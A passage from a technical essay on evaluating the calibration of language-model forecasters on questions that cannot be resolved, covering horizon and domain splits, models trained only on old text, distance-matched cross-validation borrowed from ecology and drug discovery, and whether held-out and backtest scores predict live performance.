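The curve also mixes the effect of horizon with differences between events, even though each event has several forecasts. The short-range scores cover every event, but an event that opened two days before its close has no forecast from a month before, so the long-range scores cover only long-lived events. Sport accounts for 76% of the 1,367 events, and if sports questions usually open shortly before a match, the mix of topics also changes with horizon. Comparing only events with forecasts at every horizon would fix this.

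Yang, Mahns and colleagues recommend comparing models with the market at each horizon instead of relying on raw Brier scores. They report calibration separately, but pool it across horizons. GPT-5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042 and the market had 0.069, although their Brier scores were almost the same (0.184 and 0.187). A pooled ECE can hide overconfidence at long horizons if underconfidence at short horizons cancels it out.

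*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect in a test of six models on five real events with the names replaced and the dates shifted. The average score rose from 66.7 out of 100 for early forecasts to 68.7 for late ones, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 75.1 to 69.6. The benchmark calls this a calibration score, but it measures the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 70% gives an expected error of 0.42, while forecasting 100% gives only 0.30.

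### One question with several deadlines

ForecastBench combines the two designs. For questions based on regularly updated data, such as the number of protests in Niger, Karger and colleagues keep the subject and the forecast date fixed and change only the deadline. The deadlines are 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years after the forecast date. They ask for only one forecast on each prediction-market question, because those questions come with their own deadlines.

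This design keeps the topic the same, but the base rate can still change. A share price is more likely to be above today's level in ten years than in a week, so an evaluator needs to calculate skill separately at each horizon.

The first results, from 2024, combine the four shortest horizons. On the data questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.118 and the best language model had 0.138, but these averages don't show how quickly either became less accurate at longer horizons. The ten-year questions from that round will resolve in 2034, long after the models tested have stopped being useful in practice.

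The latest results have a similar limitation. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity between AI systems and superforecasters, but at the time new systems entered the main ranking after 50 days, when only their 7-day and 30-day data forecasts had come due. Good Judgment had earlier objected, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that the resolved questions leaned toward short horizons and subjects with plentiful data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its objection still applies to the newest systems, whose parity is mostly on forecasts made weeks ahead.

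A simulation can test forecasts over long horizons without a long wait for the answers. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks models about the future of a simulated world, then moves that world forward 30 to 210 turns. Across nine models, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.205 at the shortest of seven horizons, peaked at 0.287 at the fifth and was 0.264 at the longest.

These figures are some of the best evidence that calibration itself gets worse at longer horizons. A calibrated forecaster's expected score is at most 0.25, and both 0.264 and 0.287 are higher. They suggest miscalibration, probably overconfidence, as long as the questions come from enough separate simulated histories that chance doesn't explain the excess. How well this applies to the real world depends on how closely the simulation resembles it.

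*LEAP* (2026), which tests a new method for eliciting forecasts, gives weaker evidence of the same problem. The standard method put too much probability on one answer, while the new one spread probability more cautiously. The new method's advantage grew as the horizon increased from 7 to 30 to 60 days. Caution may matter more at longer horizons, but each horizon has different questions, and the paper reports calibration only for all of them together.

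### Stock prices from one day to six months

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, used eight horizons, from 1 to 126 trading days (about six months). A model researches a company using information from before a given date, then predicts how much its share price will change. A forecast in the wrong direction scores 0. Otherwise the score is

100 × 2 × (smaller change) / (predicted change + actual change),

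ignoring signs, so predicting a 3% rise before a 5% rise scores 75.

Two Qwen models were trained on tasks from 2011 to 2023 and tested, along with several commercial and open-weight models, on 396 tasks from May 2025 onwards. The 16-month gap between the training and test tasks does not lengthen any forecast, since the longest still looks six months ahead.

| Model | 232 tasks, 1–10 days | 164 tasks, 21–126 days |
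|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen, 30 billion parameters | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| Trained Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| GLM-5.3, without this training | 48.9 | 57.4 |

The trained models did somewhat worse at long range, but GLM-5.3 did better. Memory may explain part of GLM's result. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, after many of the outcomes, and a company's rise over six months is probably easier to remember than its price change on one day. The scores of GLM and two other leading models fell by roughly 15 to 45 points from the earliest test period to the latest, while a simple rule that follows recent trends scored about the same throughout. The trained models should not have this problem, because the original Qwen models came out just before the test period began.

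Guo and colleagues also used the outcomes to select tasks, keeping those where the evidence available at the time supported the later price movement. In the last test period, 130 of 412 candidates passed. The six forecasters scored 30–44% lower on all 412 than on those 130. The comparison by horizon uses only the selected tasks, so it cannot show how much harder long-range forecasting is when the evidence is misleading.

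None of these scores measures calibration, because the models gave a single predicted change without probabilities. One experiment provides limited evidence about whether a correction fitted at one horizon would work at another. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model predicted changes that were far too small. Multiplying all its forecasts by one constant raised its score from 24.0 to 31.6, and using a separate constant for each horizon raised it to 34.2. The best correction varies with the horizon, though a single constant gave most of the improvement.

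Corrections for uncertainty may vary more across horizons. If daily price changes are independent and equally variable, the typical size of a change grows with the square root of time, so a change over six months (126 trading days) is typically about 11 times as large as a change over one day. A forecaster that learned its interval widths from one-day changes and used them for six-month changes would be extremely overconfident.

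A direct test would be to train a model on the 1,975 training tasks of up to 10 days and score it on the 164 long-range test tasks. Guo and colleagues trained on all eight horizons together, so their trained models had already received feedback on long-range tasks.

### Models trained only on old text

To test forecasts made decades ahead, researchers can train a model only on text from before a chosen year. For example, a model with a 1930 cutoff could forecast the US population in 1950, and the evaluator could look up the answer immediately.

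Several such models appeared in 2025 and 2026. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained the 7-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes similar models for Polish and lists Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built ChronoGPT, which has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

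Model families with several training cutoffs suit a split by horizon particularly well. An evaluator could ask every version of ChronoGPT with a cutoff up to 2019 about an event in 2020. Each version would forecast the same event from a different date, and the evaluator would not have to tell the earlier versions to ignore later information, because they lack it.

So far, the main forecasting-related results for these models concern surprise. Luo and colleagues measured how low a probability their model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Surprise was higher for events after the cutoff in models trained on old text, but changed little over the centuries in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on modern text. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes talkie's developers as reporting that its surprise rose after the cutoff, especially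 for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The developers say they are still working on tests of how forecasting worsens with distance.

Surprise does not measure calibration, because the lists contain only events that happened, and a model that assigned a high probability to every possible event would do well. A description may also be surprising because it mentions television or satellites, words rare or absent in the training text, even if the model rated the event itself as plausible. Measuring calibration requires questions that could have gone either way, with similar wording for each answer. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. One wrong prediction reveals little about calibration, since a sensible forecaster in 1930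 might also have put the chance of such a war below 50%.

Later text can also get into the training data. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes from scanned books, but warn that they could not guarantee they had removed all later text. They report that talkie correctly names the US president in 1936. Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so this could be a good guess, but they regard it as a leak. Such leaks would make long-range forecasts look better than they are.

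Teaching a model trained on old text to answer questions can also leak later knowledge into it, because developers usually train it on answers that people or models write today. To reduce this risk, Luo and colleagues took the answers from old documents and allowed only words from the source passage, plus a short list of common function words. But Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples.

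These models are also weak. On a test of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM got 43% right and talkie 56%, compared with 77% for a modern Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters. If an old-text model gives poor probabilities for events 50 years ahead, the cause may be its general weakness. Testing the same model on events one year ahead would help separate this weakness from the effect of the horizon. A second comparison would also help. talkie-lm's release page *talkie 13b* describes a version of talkie with the same design and amount of computing, but trained on modern text. If that version cannot answer a question about 1950 either, the old-text model's failure may have nothing to do with the horizon.

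Results may also depend on how evaluators obtain the probabilities. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930. Old-text models did best when the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the possible answers, but they could not compete with commercial models at writing answers. The test did not involve forecasting, but its results suggest comparing the probabilities an old-text model assigns to "yes" and "no" instead of asking it to write a percentage.

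Even a perfect old-text model could be tested against only one history. An evaluator could write thousands of questions about the 1940s, but the Second World War would affect most of the answers. Using several cutoffs helps somewhat, but there have been very few independent 30-year periods since 1900.

### Far-off events and facts nobody will observe

A split by horizon resembles questions that cannot be checked now only because their dates are far off, such as whether a particular country will have nuclear weapons in 2060. Observers will probably be able to answer that question in 2060. The split varies how much can happen between the forecast and the date it concerns, which is also the main difference between short-range and long-range versions of the question.

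The resemblance is much weaker for questions without any observable outcome. For example, the question of whether the US economy would have done better in the 1990s under another president has no resolution date, and so no forecast horizon to lengthen. The models in Forecast-Dojo improved as news arrived, but later news can't report how the economy would have done under that president.

Questions about private intentions can take decades to resolve. If an archive opening in 2045 reveals what an official meant by an ambiguous promise in 1995, the answer will have taken 50 years to emerge. But answering the question before then means interpreting incomplete evidence about the past, while a long-range forecaster has to allow for events that have not happened yet. A forecaster could be well calibrated about events decades away and still be badly overconfident about what people privately meant.

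## How closely a split can match the real shift

Evaluators can compare unresolved questions with resolved ones on everything except the answers, including wording, subject, date and the probability a forecaster gives each one. They can then choose a held-out group of resolved questions that resembles the unresolved ones as closely as possible.

### Telling the questions apart

A simple way to compare two groups of questions is to train a classifier to tell them apart. If it does no better than guessing on questions it has not seen, the groups are alike in the features it uses. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the general method. For forecasting questions, it would work like this:

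1. Take equal numbers of questions from the two groups and label each question with its group.
2. Shuffle them and divide them into a training part and a test part, with all the questions about one event in the same part.
3. Train the classifier on the wording, topic, dates and forecasts, but not the answers.
4. Measure how often it assigns the test questions to the right group.
5. Compare this accuracy with 50%. If the groups do not differ, the standard error is 1/(2√n) for n independent test questions. With 400 of them it is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 54% is unlikely to be chance.

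The evaluator runs the test on the source and held-out questions, then on the held-out and target questions.

| Source or held-out? | Held-out or target? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Well above 50% | Near 50% | The split creates a shift, and the held-out questions resemble the targets. This is the best result. |
| Well above 50% | Well above 50% | The split creates a shift, but it differs in kind or size from the shift to the targets. |
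| Near 50% | Well above 50% | The split is close to a random one, and the targets differ from both groups. |
| Near 50% | Near 50% | All three groups look alike, so a random split would do as well. |

A result near 50% means little if there are few test questions. If a classifier's true accuracy is 55%, then by Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula the test has a 26% chance of detecting the difference from 50% with 100 test questions, and a 94% chance with 1,000. A weak classifier can also miss differences that a better one would find.

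An accuracy close to 100% will probably be the more common problem. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared machine-learning papers from different subfields, their neural network detected the difference in essentially every trial, with no more than 394 test papers. Forecasting questions are at least as easy to tell apart. A classifier can recognize most questions about what might have happened by the words "would have". Many resolved questions also follow fixed templates. In the ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 came from one database of armed conflicts. It helps to repeat the test without the wording, using only features that could plausibly affect calibration, such as the subject, the amount of news coverage and the kind of evidence available.

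Even then, a difference may not matter, as Larson and Shah found when they split sentences by length. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found that classifiers of this kind tend to help describe a shift and judge whether it is harmful. But judging harm requires some answers, and the evaluator has them for the held-out questions but not for the targets.

The classifier's mistakes may be more useful than its accuracy. An evaluator can train it to separate all the resolved questions from the targets, then hold out the resolved questions it misclassifies as targets, since these are the best stand-ins available. If only 60 of 10,000 resolved questions are misclassified this way, the evaluator also learns that there is little relevant evidence.

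### Matching distances on a map

Ecologists face a similar problem when they map something like forest biomass. They have measurements from some places and want to know how accurate a model's predictions are everywhere else. Field sites often lie close together, so a random split tests the model on places right beside those it was trained on. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a world map of soil worms for which a random split gave an R² (the share of variation the model explains) of 0.46 and a split by region gave 0.19.

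Splitting by region can also make the test harder than the real task. This happens when the sites are spread evenly, because every place on the map then has a site nearby. In 2022, Carles Milà and colleagues proposed choosing the split to match the task, a method they call *nearest-neighbour distance matching*. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) explain in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* that the original version holds out one site at a time and removes some of the other sites from training, so that the distances from held-out sites to their nearest training site follow the same distribution as the distances from the rest of the map to its nearest site.

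This is slow, because it means training one model per site. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, introduced a version that divides the sites into a few groups, or folds, and cut the time for 4,000 clustered sites from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes. It has five steps:

1. For each place where the model will make a prediction, find the distance to the nearest site.
2. For each site, find the distance to the nearest other site. If these distances are not significantly shorter than those in step 1, use a random split and stop.
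3. Otherwise, sort the sites into clusters, trying many different numbers of clusters, and merge each set of clusters into the required number of folds.
4. For each of these candidate splits, find the distance from every site to the nearest site in another fold.
5. Choose the split whose distances best match those from step 1. The measure of mismatch, W, is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, so 0 is a perfect match.

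### An illustration with twelve questions

The method needs only a measure of distance, so an evaluator could apply it to forecasting questions. As an example with invented numbers, suppose readers rate each question from 0 (an official figure will settle it) to 25 (the answer depends entirely on what somebody privately thought). Eight resolved questions have ratings of 1, 2, 5, 6, 11, 12, 15 and 16, and four target questions have ratings of 9, 19, 20 and 21.

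The targets are 2, 3, 4 and 5 points from their nearest resolved questions. Every resolved question has another 1 point away, so a random split would probably be too easy. The table compares three ways to divide the resolved questions into two folds. To calculate W, the evaluator sorts both sets of distances, counts each target twice to make the sets equal in size, and averages the differences.

| First fold | Second fold | Distances to the other fold | W |
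|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 11, 15 | 2, 6, 12, 16 | All 1 | 2.5 |
| 1, 2, 11, 12 | 5, 6, 15, 16 | 3 or 4 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 11, 12, 15, 16 | 5 to 10 | 4.0 |

The second split matches the real shift best. The first is too easy, and the third, which separates the public questions from the private ones most sharply, is too hard. The evaluator would fit a recalibration map on one fold, score it on the other, then swap the folds and combine all the scores. A real pool would need hundreds of questions.

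The example also shows a weakness of the method, which ignores the direction of the distances. Three of the four targets are more private than any resolved question. In the chosen split, only the questions rated 15 and 16 are more private than everything in the other fold. The split therefore mostly tests whether calibration holds across gaps in the ratings, while the evaluator mostly wants to know whether it holds beyond the top of the range. The choice of scale also matters, because a perfect match on privacy could be useless if calibration depends on how often forecasters get feedback and not on privacy.

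### How well matching works

Mapmakers can check the method with simulations in which they know the true value everywhere. In Linnenbrink and colleagues' 2024 simulation of the Iberian Peninsula, splits with a lower W gave better estimates of the map's accuracy, and W explained 60–73% of the variation in how far off the estimates were. In a second simulation, of biomass across Europe, W explained only 28%. The researchers suggest that differences in features such as climate, which geographical distance does not capture, may also have affected the estimates.

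In a 2026 study, Linnenbrink and colleagues simulated maps of forest biomass in the Amazon 100 times for each of four arrangements of field sites. Matched splits gave reliable estimates for three of these arrangements. In the fourth, the case most like unresolvable questions, all the sites lay outside the area of interest. Even matched splits then made the model look more accurate than it was, because rearranging the sites could not reproduce conditions that existed at none of them.

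They propose limiting any conclusion to the *area of applicability*, the places that differ from the training data no more than the held-out sites did. In the invented example, a simplified version of this rule would exclude the target rated 21, because it is 5 points from the nearest resolved question and the chosen split tests distances of 4 at most. A random split tests only distances of 1, so it would support no conclusion about any of the four targets. A strict version of the rule might exclude every question about private intentions or alternative histories.

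An evaluator can also keep an existing split and reweight the held-out results to resemble the targets. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) does this with *target-weighted cross-validation*. Reweighting cannot make up for a kind of question that is missing entirely from the held-out set.

Linnenbrink and colleagues stress that only a random sample from the target area gives an unbiased estimate. Ecologists can in principle collect such a sample by visiting randomly chosen places, however remote. Evaluators can do the equivalent only for questions that somebody could answer with enough effort.

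### Imitating time in drug discovery

Researchers developing a drug make many related compounds over several years and use the early results to design the later ones. A model that predicts which compounds will work therefore has to make predictions about compounds unlike those it was trained on. In 2013, the chemist Robert Sheridan described testing such models with a time split, which trains them on the early compounds and tests them on the late ones. Random splits tend to overestimate how well the models perform, while splits that hold out the compounds with the fewest close relatives tend to underestimate it.

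Public datasets usually don't record the order in which researchers made the compounds. Landrum, Beckers and colleagues (2023), in *SIMPD*, worked out what a time split looks like from projects with known dates, so that they could imitate it elsewhere:

1. They took 138 datasets from the drug company Novartis and compared the earliest 80% of compounds in each with the latest 20%. The later compounds tended to be larger, more polar and harder to make. They were also more like each other than like the earlier compounds.
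2. They turned these patterns into eight objectives. For example, the median compound in the test set should have about three more atoms, not counting hydrogen, than the median compound in the training set.
3. For each dataset, a genetic algorithm started with 500 candidate splits. Over 300 rounds, it combined and altered them, keeping those that came closest to the objectives.
4. They scored the final candidates on how well they met the objectives and used the best one.

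The simulated splits predicted performance on the real time splits better than the other two kinds did, but they were still too optimistic. The test also favoured the simulated splits, because Landrum and colleagues used the same 138 datasets to find the patterns and to check the results. Two of the objectives were the shares of active compounds before and after the real dividing date. For unresolvable questions, the equivalent would be the share of targets whose true answer is yes, which nobody knows.

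Evaluators could learn about the shift from questions that stayed open for years until a leak, a trial or the opening of an archive settled them. They could compare these late-resolving questions with ones that resolved on schedule, then build splits with the same differences. Such splits would probably imitate the real shift better than splits based on an arbitrary choice of domain. However, the late-resolving questions left evidence behind, and the questions that never resolve may not have.

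### Why questions fail to resolve

The appropriate split depends partly on why the target questions have no answers. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the little evidence available. The researchers asked eight language models to write short-term questions that would help forecast 293 longer-term ones from Polymarket. Another model searched the news for answers but could not settle 192 of the 2,344 short-term questions (8%). The researchers classified a sample of 50 of these.

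| Cause | Cases | Example | Closest split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 25 | Revenue of the cryptocurrency wallet Phantom on a given day, which a live dashboard shows but news sources do not archive | By domain, holding out obscure subjects |
| Timing | 9 | An official report that came out after the deadline | By horizon, if the event itself was late |
| Observability | 16 | Whether at least two women would appear on *TIME* covers during a given period | None |

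A split by domain can imitate missing data if forecasters do worse on obscure subjects because they have less to read and get less feedback. The evaluator would hold out subjects with little news coverage. The split is a poor match if the data are missing for a reason connected with the answer, as when a company stops publishing a figure because it is embarrassing.

Timing is the least worrying reason a question cannot be checked, since the evaluator can often wait for the answer. If the event was postponed, a split by horizon imitates the longer wait. But if the event happened on time and only the report was late, the forecaster's task has not changed, so the split would overstate its difficulty.

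The *TIME* example shows why no split imitates the third cause. Two covers are enough to establish a yes, but establishing a no means checking every cover in the period, so the answer affects whether the question resolves. Suppose 1,000 such questions each have a 30% chance of a yes, and 90% of the yes answers get resolved but only 60% of the no answers. The resolved group then contains 270 yes answers and 420 no answers, a yes rate of 39%. The unresolved group contains 30 yes answers and 280 no answers, a yes rate of 10%. A forecaster who correctly said 30% each time looks 9 points too low on the resolved questions and is 20 points too high on the unresolved ones. A recalibration map fitted on the resolved questions would raise the forecasts and increase the error on the unresolved questions.

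With only 50 cases, these proportions are rough, and they depend on which model wrote the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote eight of the unresolvable questions in the sample, and five of those failed because of observability. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote six, and four of those failed because of timing. The search for answers was also limited, because the model that did it relied on news articles and was told to call a question unresolvable whenever it was uncertain.

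A determined person could look up every *TIME* cover or buy the missing revenue data. An evaluator could therefore pick 50 unresolved questions at random, pay investigators to answer as many as they can, and score the forecaster on the results. If the investigators answered all 50, the score would be an unbiased estimate of the forecaster's score on the whole unresolved group, with no need for a stand-in. Each question they couldn't answer would bring back some of the original uncertainty.

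CruxBench has no category for private intentions or for what would have happened otherwise, because Dai and colleagues told the models to write questions that a reliable public source could settle within a month. More investigators would not help settle most questions about intentions or "what if" scenarios. Randomised experiments offer a partial substitute for some "what if" questions, because a control group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment. An evaluator could therefore hold out the results of experiments as a domain. That domain would not include questions such as how a country would have fared under a different governing party, because nobody can randomise which party governs.

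### The same evidence in two different worlds

Suppose an evaluator does everything well. In nine held-out domains, events that the forecaster gives an 80% chance happen 74% to 80% of the time. A classifier cannot tell the held-out questions from the targets, and the distances match. The forecaster then assigns 80% to each of 1,000 target questions.

In one possible world, 800 of the 1,000 statements are true and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. In another, only 400 are true. The evaluator sees the same questions, forecasts, resolved answers and test results in both worlds. The evaluator can't calculate the forecaster's Brier score on the targets, but it would be 0.16 in the first world and 0.40 in the second, which is much worse than the score for always forecasting 50%.

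The second world is plausible. Suppose the questions are about whether officials' explanations of their own decisions are true, and the forecaster mostly believes them. Officials may be fairly honest when somebody could check, because lying is risky, and much less honest when nobody can. The forecaster's trust would then be justified on the questions that resolve but misplaced on the rest.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) contains a general proof that the evaluator must assume something about how the source and target questions differ. The evaluator can estimate every classifier's accuracy on the targets only if this assumption and the data together determine the probability of each answer given the question's features.

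Covariate shift is one such assumption, but other reasonable assumptions can give very different results. Imagine questions about whether products have a hidden defect. Among the resolved cases, half the products are defective, and customers have complained about 80% of the defective products and 20% of the sound ones. A forecaster who says 80% when there are complaints and 20% when there are none is perfectly calibrated. Among the unresolved cases, customers have complained about 70% of the products. There are at least two possible explanations:

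- Customers have become quicker to complain about everything, and a complaint means the same as before. This is covariate shift, and the forecaster is still perfectly calibrated.
- Defects have become more common, and customers complain about defective and sound products at the same rates as before. Statisticians call this *label shift*. About 83% of the products must then be defective, including 95% of those with complaints and 56% of those without. The forecaster's 20% is too low by 36 points.

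The data fit both explanations equally well. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* uses the same two assumptions to show that no single method can be right in both cases. To choose between them, the evaluator needs outside knowledge, such as whether the company recently changed its factory or its complaints form.

### The tenth domain

An evaluator might try to avoid such assumptions with an argument about ranks. Suppose that the evaluator has measured the degradation in K held-out domains and wants to know about one more. If the K + 1 domains are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, each is equally likely to have the worst degradation. The chance that the new domain is worse than all the others is therefore

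1 / (K + 1),

ignoring ties and sampling noise. With nine held-out domains, it is 10%. Getting it down to 5% takes 19 domains.

This result is attractive because it requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution. But it is limited, even for a new domain whose questions do resolve, because it does not show how much worse that domain could be. Nine narrow topics within US politics also do not count as nine separate domains, since one surprising election could affect them all.

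The main assumption fails for an unresolvable domain. The nine domains are in the held-out group because their questions resolve, and the tenth is the target because its questions do not, so their order carries information. Similarly, if a two-metre pole touches the bottom of nine ponds but not the tenth, the tenth is certainly the deepest, because its depth is why it could not be measured. The rank argument would give it only a 10% chance of being the deepest.

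The link between resolution and calibration is looser than the link between the pole and the depth, but we can expect one because forecasters learn from feedback and developers can train models only on answers that exist. Both should improve calibration in domains where questions resolve. An evaluator can look for the link by comparing calibration across domains where different shares of questions resolve. If calibration gets steadily worse as the share falls from 95% to 60%, it is likely to be worse still in an unresolvable domain. The lack of a trend would be mildly reassuring, but the evaluator would still have to extrapolate from 60% to zero and could score only the questions that resolved in each domain.

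### Splits that combine several changes

Held-out splits are better for refuting claims than for supporting them. Suppose a developer claims that statements its model gives an 80% probability are true at least 70% of the time, whatever the subject. An evaluator can refute this with a single group of resolved questions for which the claim is false, without assuming that the group resembles the targets.

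It is best to look at questions where several things change at once, because a forecaster may handle each change separately but fail when they occur together. The invented results below are for events to which a forecaster gave an 80% chance, with 100 questions in each cell.

| | Familiar domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 79% happened | 76% happened |
| Long horizon | 75% happened | 58% happened |

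Changing the domain alone lowers the score by 3 points and changing the horizon alone lowers it by 4, so an evaluator who tried only these two splits might expect a loss of about 7 points from both together, but the actual loss is 21. The 95% interval for the last cell is about 48% to 68%, which is enough to reject the developer's claim. The evaluator needs the other three cells to see that the problem comes from the combination.

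Dividing questions in two by date, domain, difficulty and horizon gives 16 cells, so 1,600 questions would put 100 in each if they were evenly spread. But the cell with hard, long-range questions from a new domain and a later period may have only ten, which gives a standard error of about 13 percentage points for an 80% forecast. Searching all the cells for a failure also makes a false alarm more likely. If a forecaster is calibrated everywhere and each cell has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 16 independent cells is 56%. The evaluator should therefore choose one or two combinations in advance.

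The target questions should guide that choice. If the targets concern private intentions, the evaluator could use questions about people's motives that newly opened archives have settled. These questions should involve little-known people in countries absent from the source questions, because a later date does not remove a model's familiarity with a subject, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi found with time-series models. Suppose the claims to which the forecaster gives an 80% probability turn out to be true only 58% of the time on these questions. Anyone who still relied on its 80% forecasts for questions that no archive will ever settle would have to explain why the forecaster should do better on them.

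## Whether held-out scores predict later performance

The only direct way to check a held-out split as a stand-in is to test it on questions that are still open. An evaluator uses the forecaster's score on the split to predict how well the forecaster will do on those questions, then waits for the answers and compares the prediction with the result.

### Predict the score, then wait

The check has five steps:

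1. Pick open questions that differ from the source questions in the way the split was meant to imitate, such as questions from a new domain. Each needs a deadline.
2. Record the forecaster's probabilities.
3. Write down the score that each split predicts, along with the simplest prediction, which is that the forecaster will do as well as on the source questions.
4. Score each question once its deadline has passed, even if the event happens sooner.
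5. See which prediction came closest.

Suppose a forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, and 79% of them happen among the source questions but only 72% in a held-out domain. The evaluator therefore predicts that 72% of the events given an 80% chance will happen in another new domain, where the questions are still open. A year later, 300 of these questions have passed their deadlines, and 201 of the events (67%) have happened. The held-out estimate was off by 5 points, while the source estimate would have been off by 12, so the split was worth having.

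It is harder to say whether the split was too easy. If the 72% also came from 300 questions, the standard error of the 5-point difference is about 3.8 points. The evaluator would need about 1,300 independent questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. Even then, they would have tested the split on only one new domain.

Paleka and colleagues say the gold standard for evaluation is to forecast open questions and wait for the answers, but that this is too slow for quick comparisons between models. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, complains that a change to an agent's prompt takes months to evaluate this way. By then the news, the mix of questions and the competing bots have changed. Running the old and new prompts on the same open questions would make the comparison fair, but it would still take months.

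The evaluator also has to fix the scoring formula in advance. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters' published index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024. Dominus traced the fall to the formula, which rescales every score by the average difficulty of the current pool of questions, and the pool had become harder. The superforecasters' average lead over the market price, measured in Brier score, was 0.0173 on both dates. A prediction of the index made in April would have seemed badly wrong for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

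### Backtests compared with live forecasts

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinForesight*, ran a check of this kind for a split by date. They tested 22 combinations of language models and research software on four financial tasks in the Chinese, US and Hong Kong markets. The tasks were to estimate a share's future price, rank companies by their returns, predict the market's reaction to an event, and forecast figures that companies had not yet published. Each task had separate versions for events from before the model's knowledge cutoff, events from after it that had already resolved, and events that were still open.

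In most comparisons, scores were higher before the cutoff than after it, as expected if the models had memorized some outcomes. For resolved events after the cutoff, Liu and colleagues tested three levels of control over the search results: no date checks, checks on each page's date, and those checks plus a language model that rejected any text that might contain later information. Stricter controls brought the backtest scores closer to the live ones.

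This is encouraging for splits by date, but the test was easy because only the date changed, while the tasks and markets stayed the same. Two errors in the backtest scores could also partly cancel, since any leaks that got past the filter would raise the scores and rejecting pages with unclear dates would lower them. Similar average scores also do not show that calibration carried over, because most of the tasks did not ask for probabilities.

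Other live checks have been too small to be conclusive. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published analyses, describes AIA Forecaster, which had a Brier score of 0.108 in a backtest on two ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median forecast. Its developers then ran it on 64 open markets in August 2025, which they acknowledged were too few to distinguish it from the market consensus. If the system's and the market's Brier scores typically differ by about 0.1 on a question, the standard error of the average difference over 64 questions is about 0.0125, roughly four times the difference in the backtest. The live test also compared the system with the market, so it could not have confirmed the backtest's result about superforecasters.

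Early live results can mislead too. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but by mid-April only one still did. Good Judgment attributes the change to noise in a small sample. That is probably part of the explanation, since models at the top of an early ranking tend to have been lucky. But the questions that resolve first also have the shortest horizons, so the later scores partly measured a different skill.

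### How quickly scores go out of date

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* contains the largest study of how well old scores predict new ones. The researchers tested 19 open-weight models on 12 datasets of dated examples, some going back to 1999. For each model and dataset, they tried to predict the next year's or month's score from earlier scores. The table gives the average error on a scale of 0 to 100.

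| Basis of the prediction | Next year's score | Next month's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Most recent score | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained time-series model | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

Using only the most recent score reduced the error by about a third for yearly predictions and a fifth for monthly ones. The error grew steadily with the age of the score, and the largest errors grew most.

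The effect was stronger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that its makers keep adding to. Predicting a model's score from its score the month before gave an average error of 8 points, compared with 19 points when using its score from a year earlier. Memorization of old problems could have caused some of this difference, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only months after each model's training cutoff. Predictions from the most recent score still had a 39% smaller error than predictions from the average of earlier scores.

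Pooling old and new scores can also lead an evaluator to choose the wrong model. On a task of sorting scientific papers by title, the average of past scores favoured Llama 3.1 70B in all 11 years for which the researchers made a prediction, but a version of Qwen3-32B was the best model in 10 of them.

However, predicting later scores with less error does not always lead to a better choice of model. For monthly predictions, much of the benefit of using the latest score came from errors that all the models shared, probably because some months had harder examples. Without those shared errors, the improvement shrank from 20% to 3%, and the latest score was worse than the long-run average at picking the best model. An evaluator deciding how far to trust a forecaster's 80% needs the level of the score, while one choosing between forecasters needs only their order, so a split can be good for one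 purpose and poor for the other.

This evidence applies only indirectly to forecasting. The datasets cover tasks such as classifying patents, rating software flaws and answering questions about medical texts, and hardly any of the examples are forecasting questions. The scores measure accuracy, not calibration. The yearly comparisons go back only eight years, whereas someone relying on a forecast about 2060 would be using an evaluation more than 30 years old.

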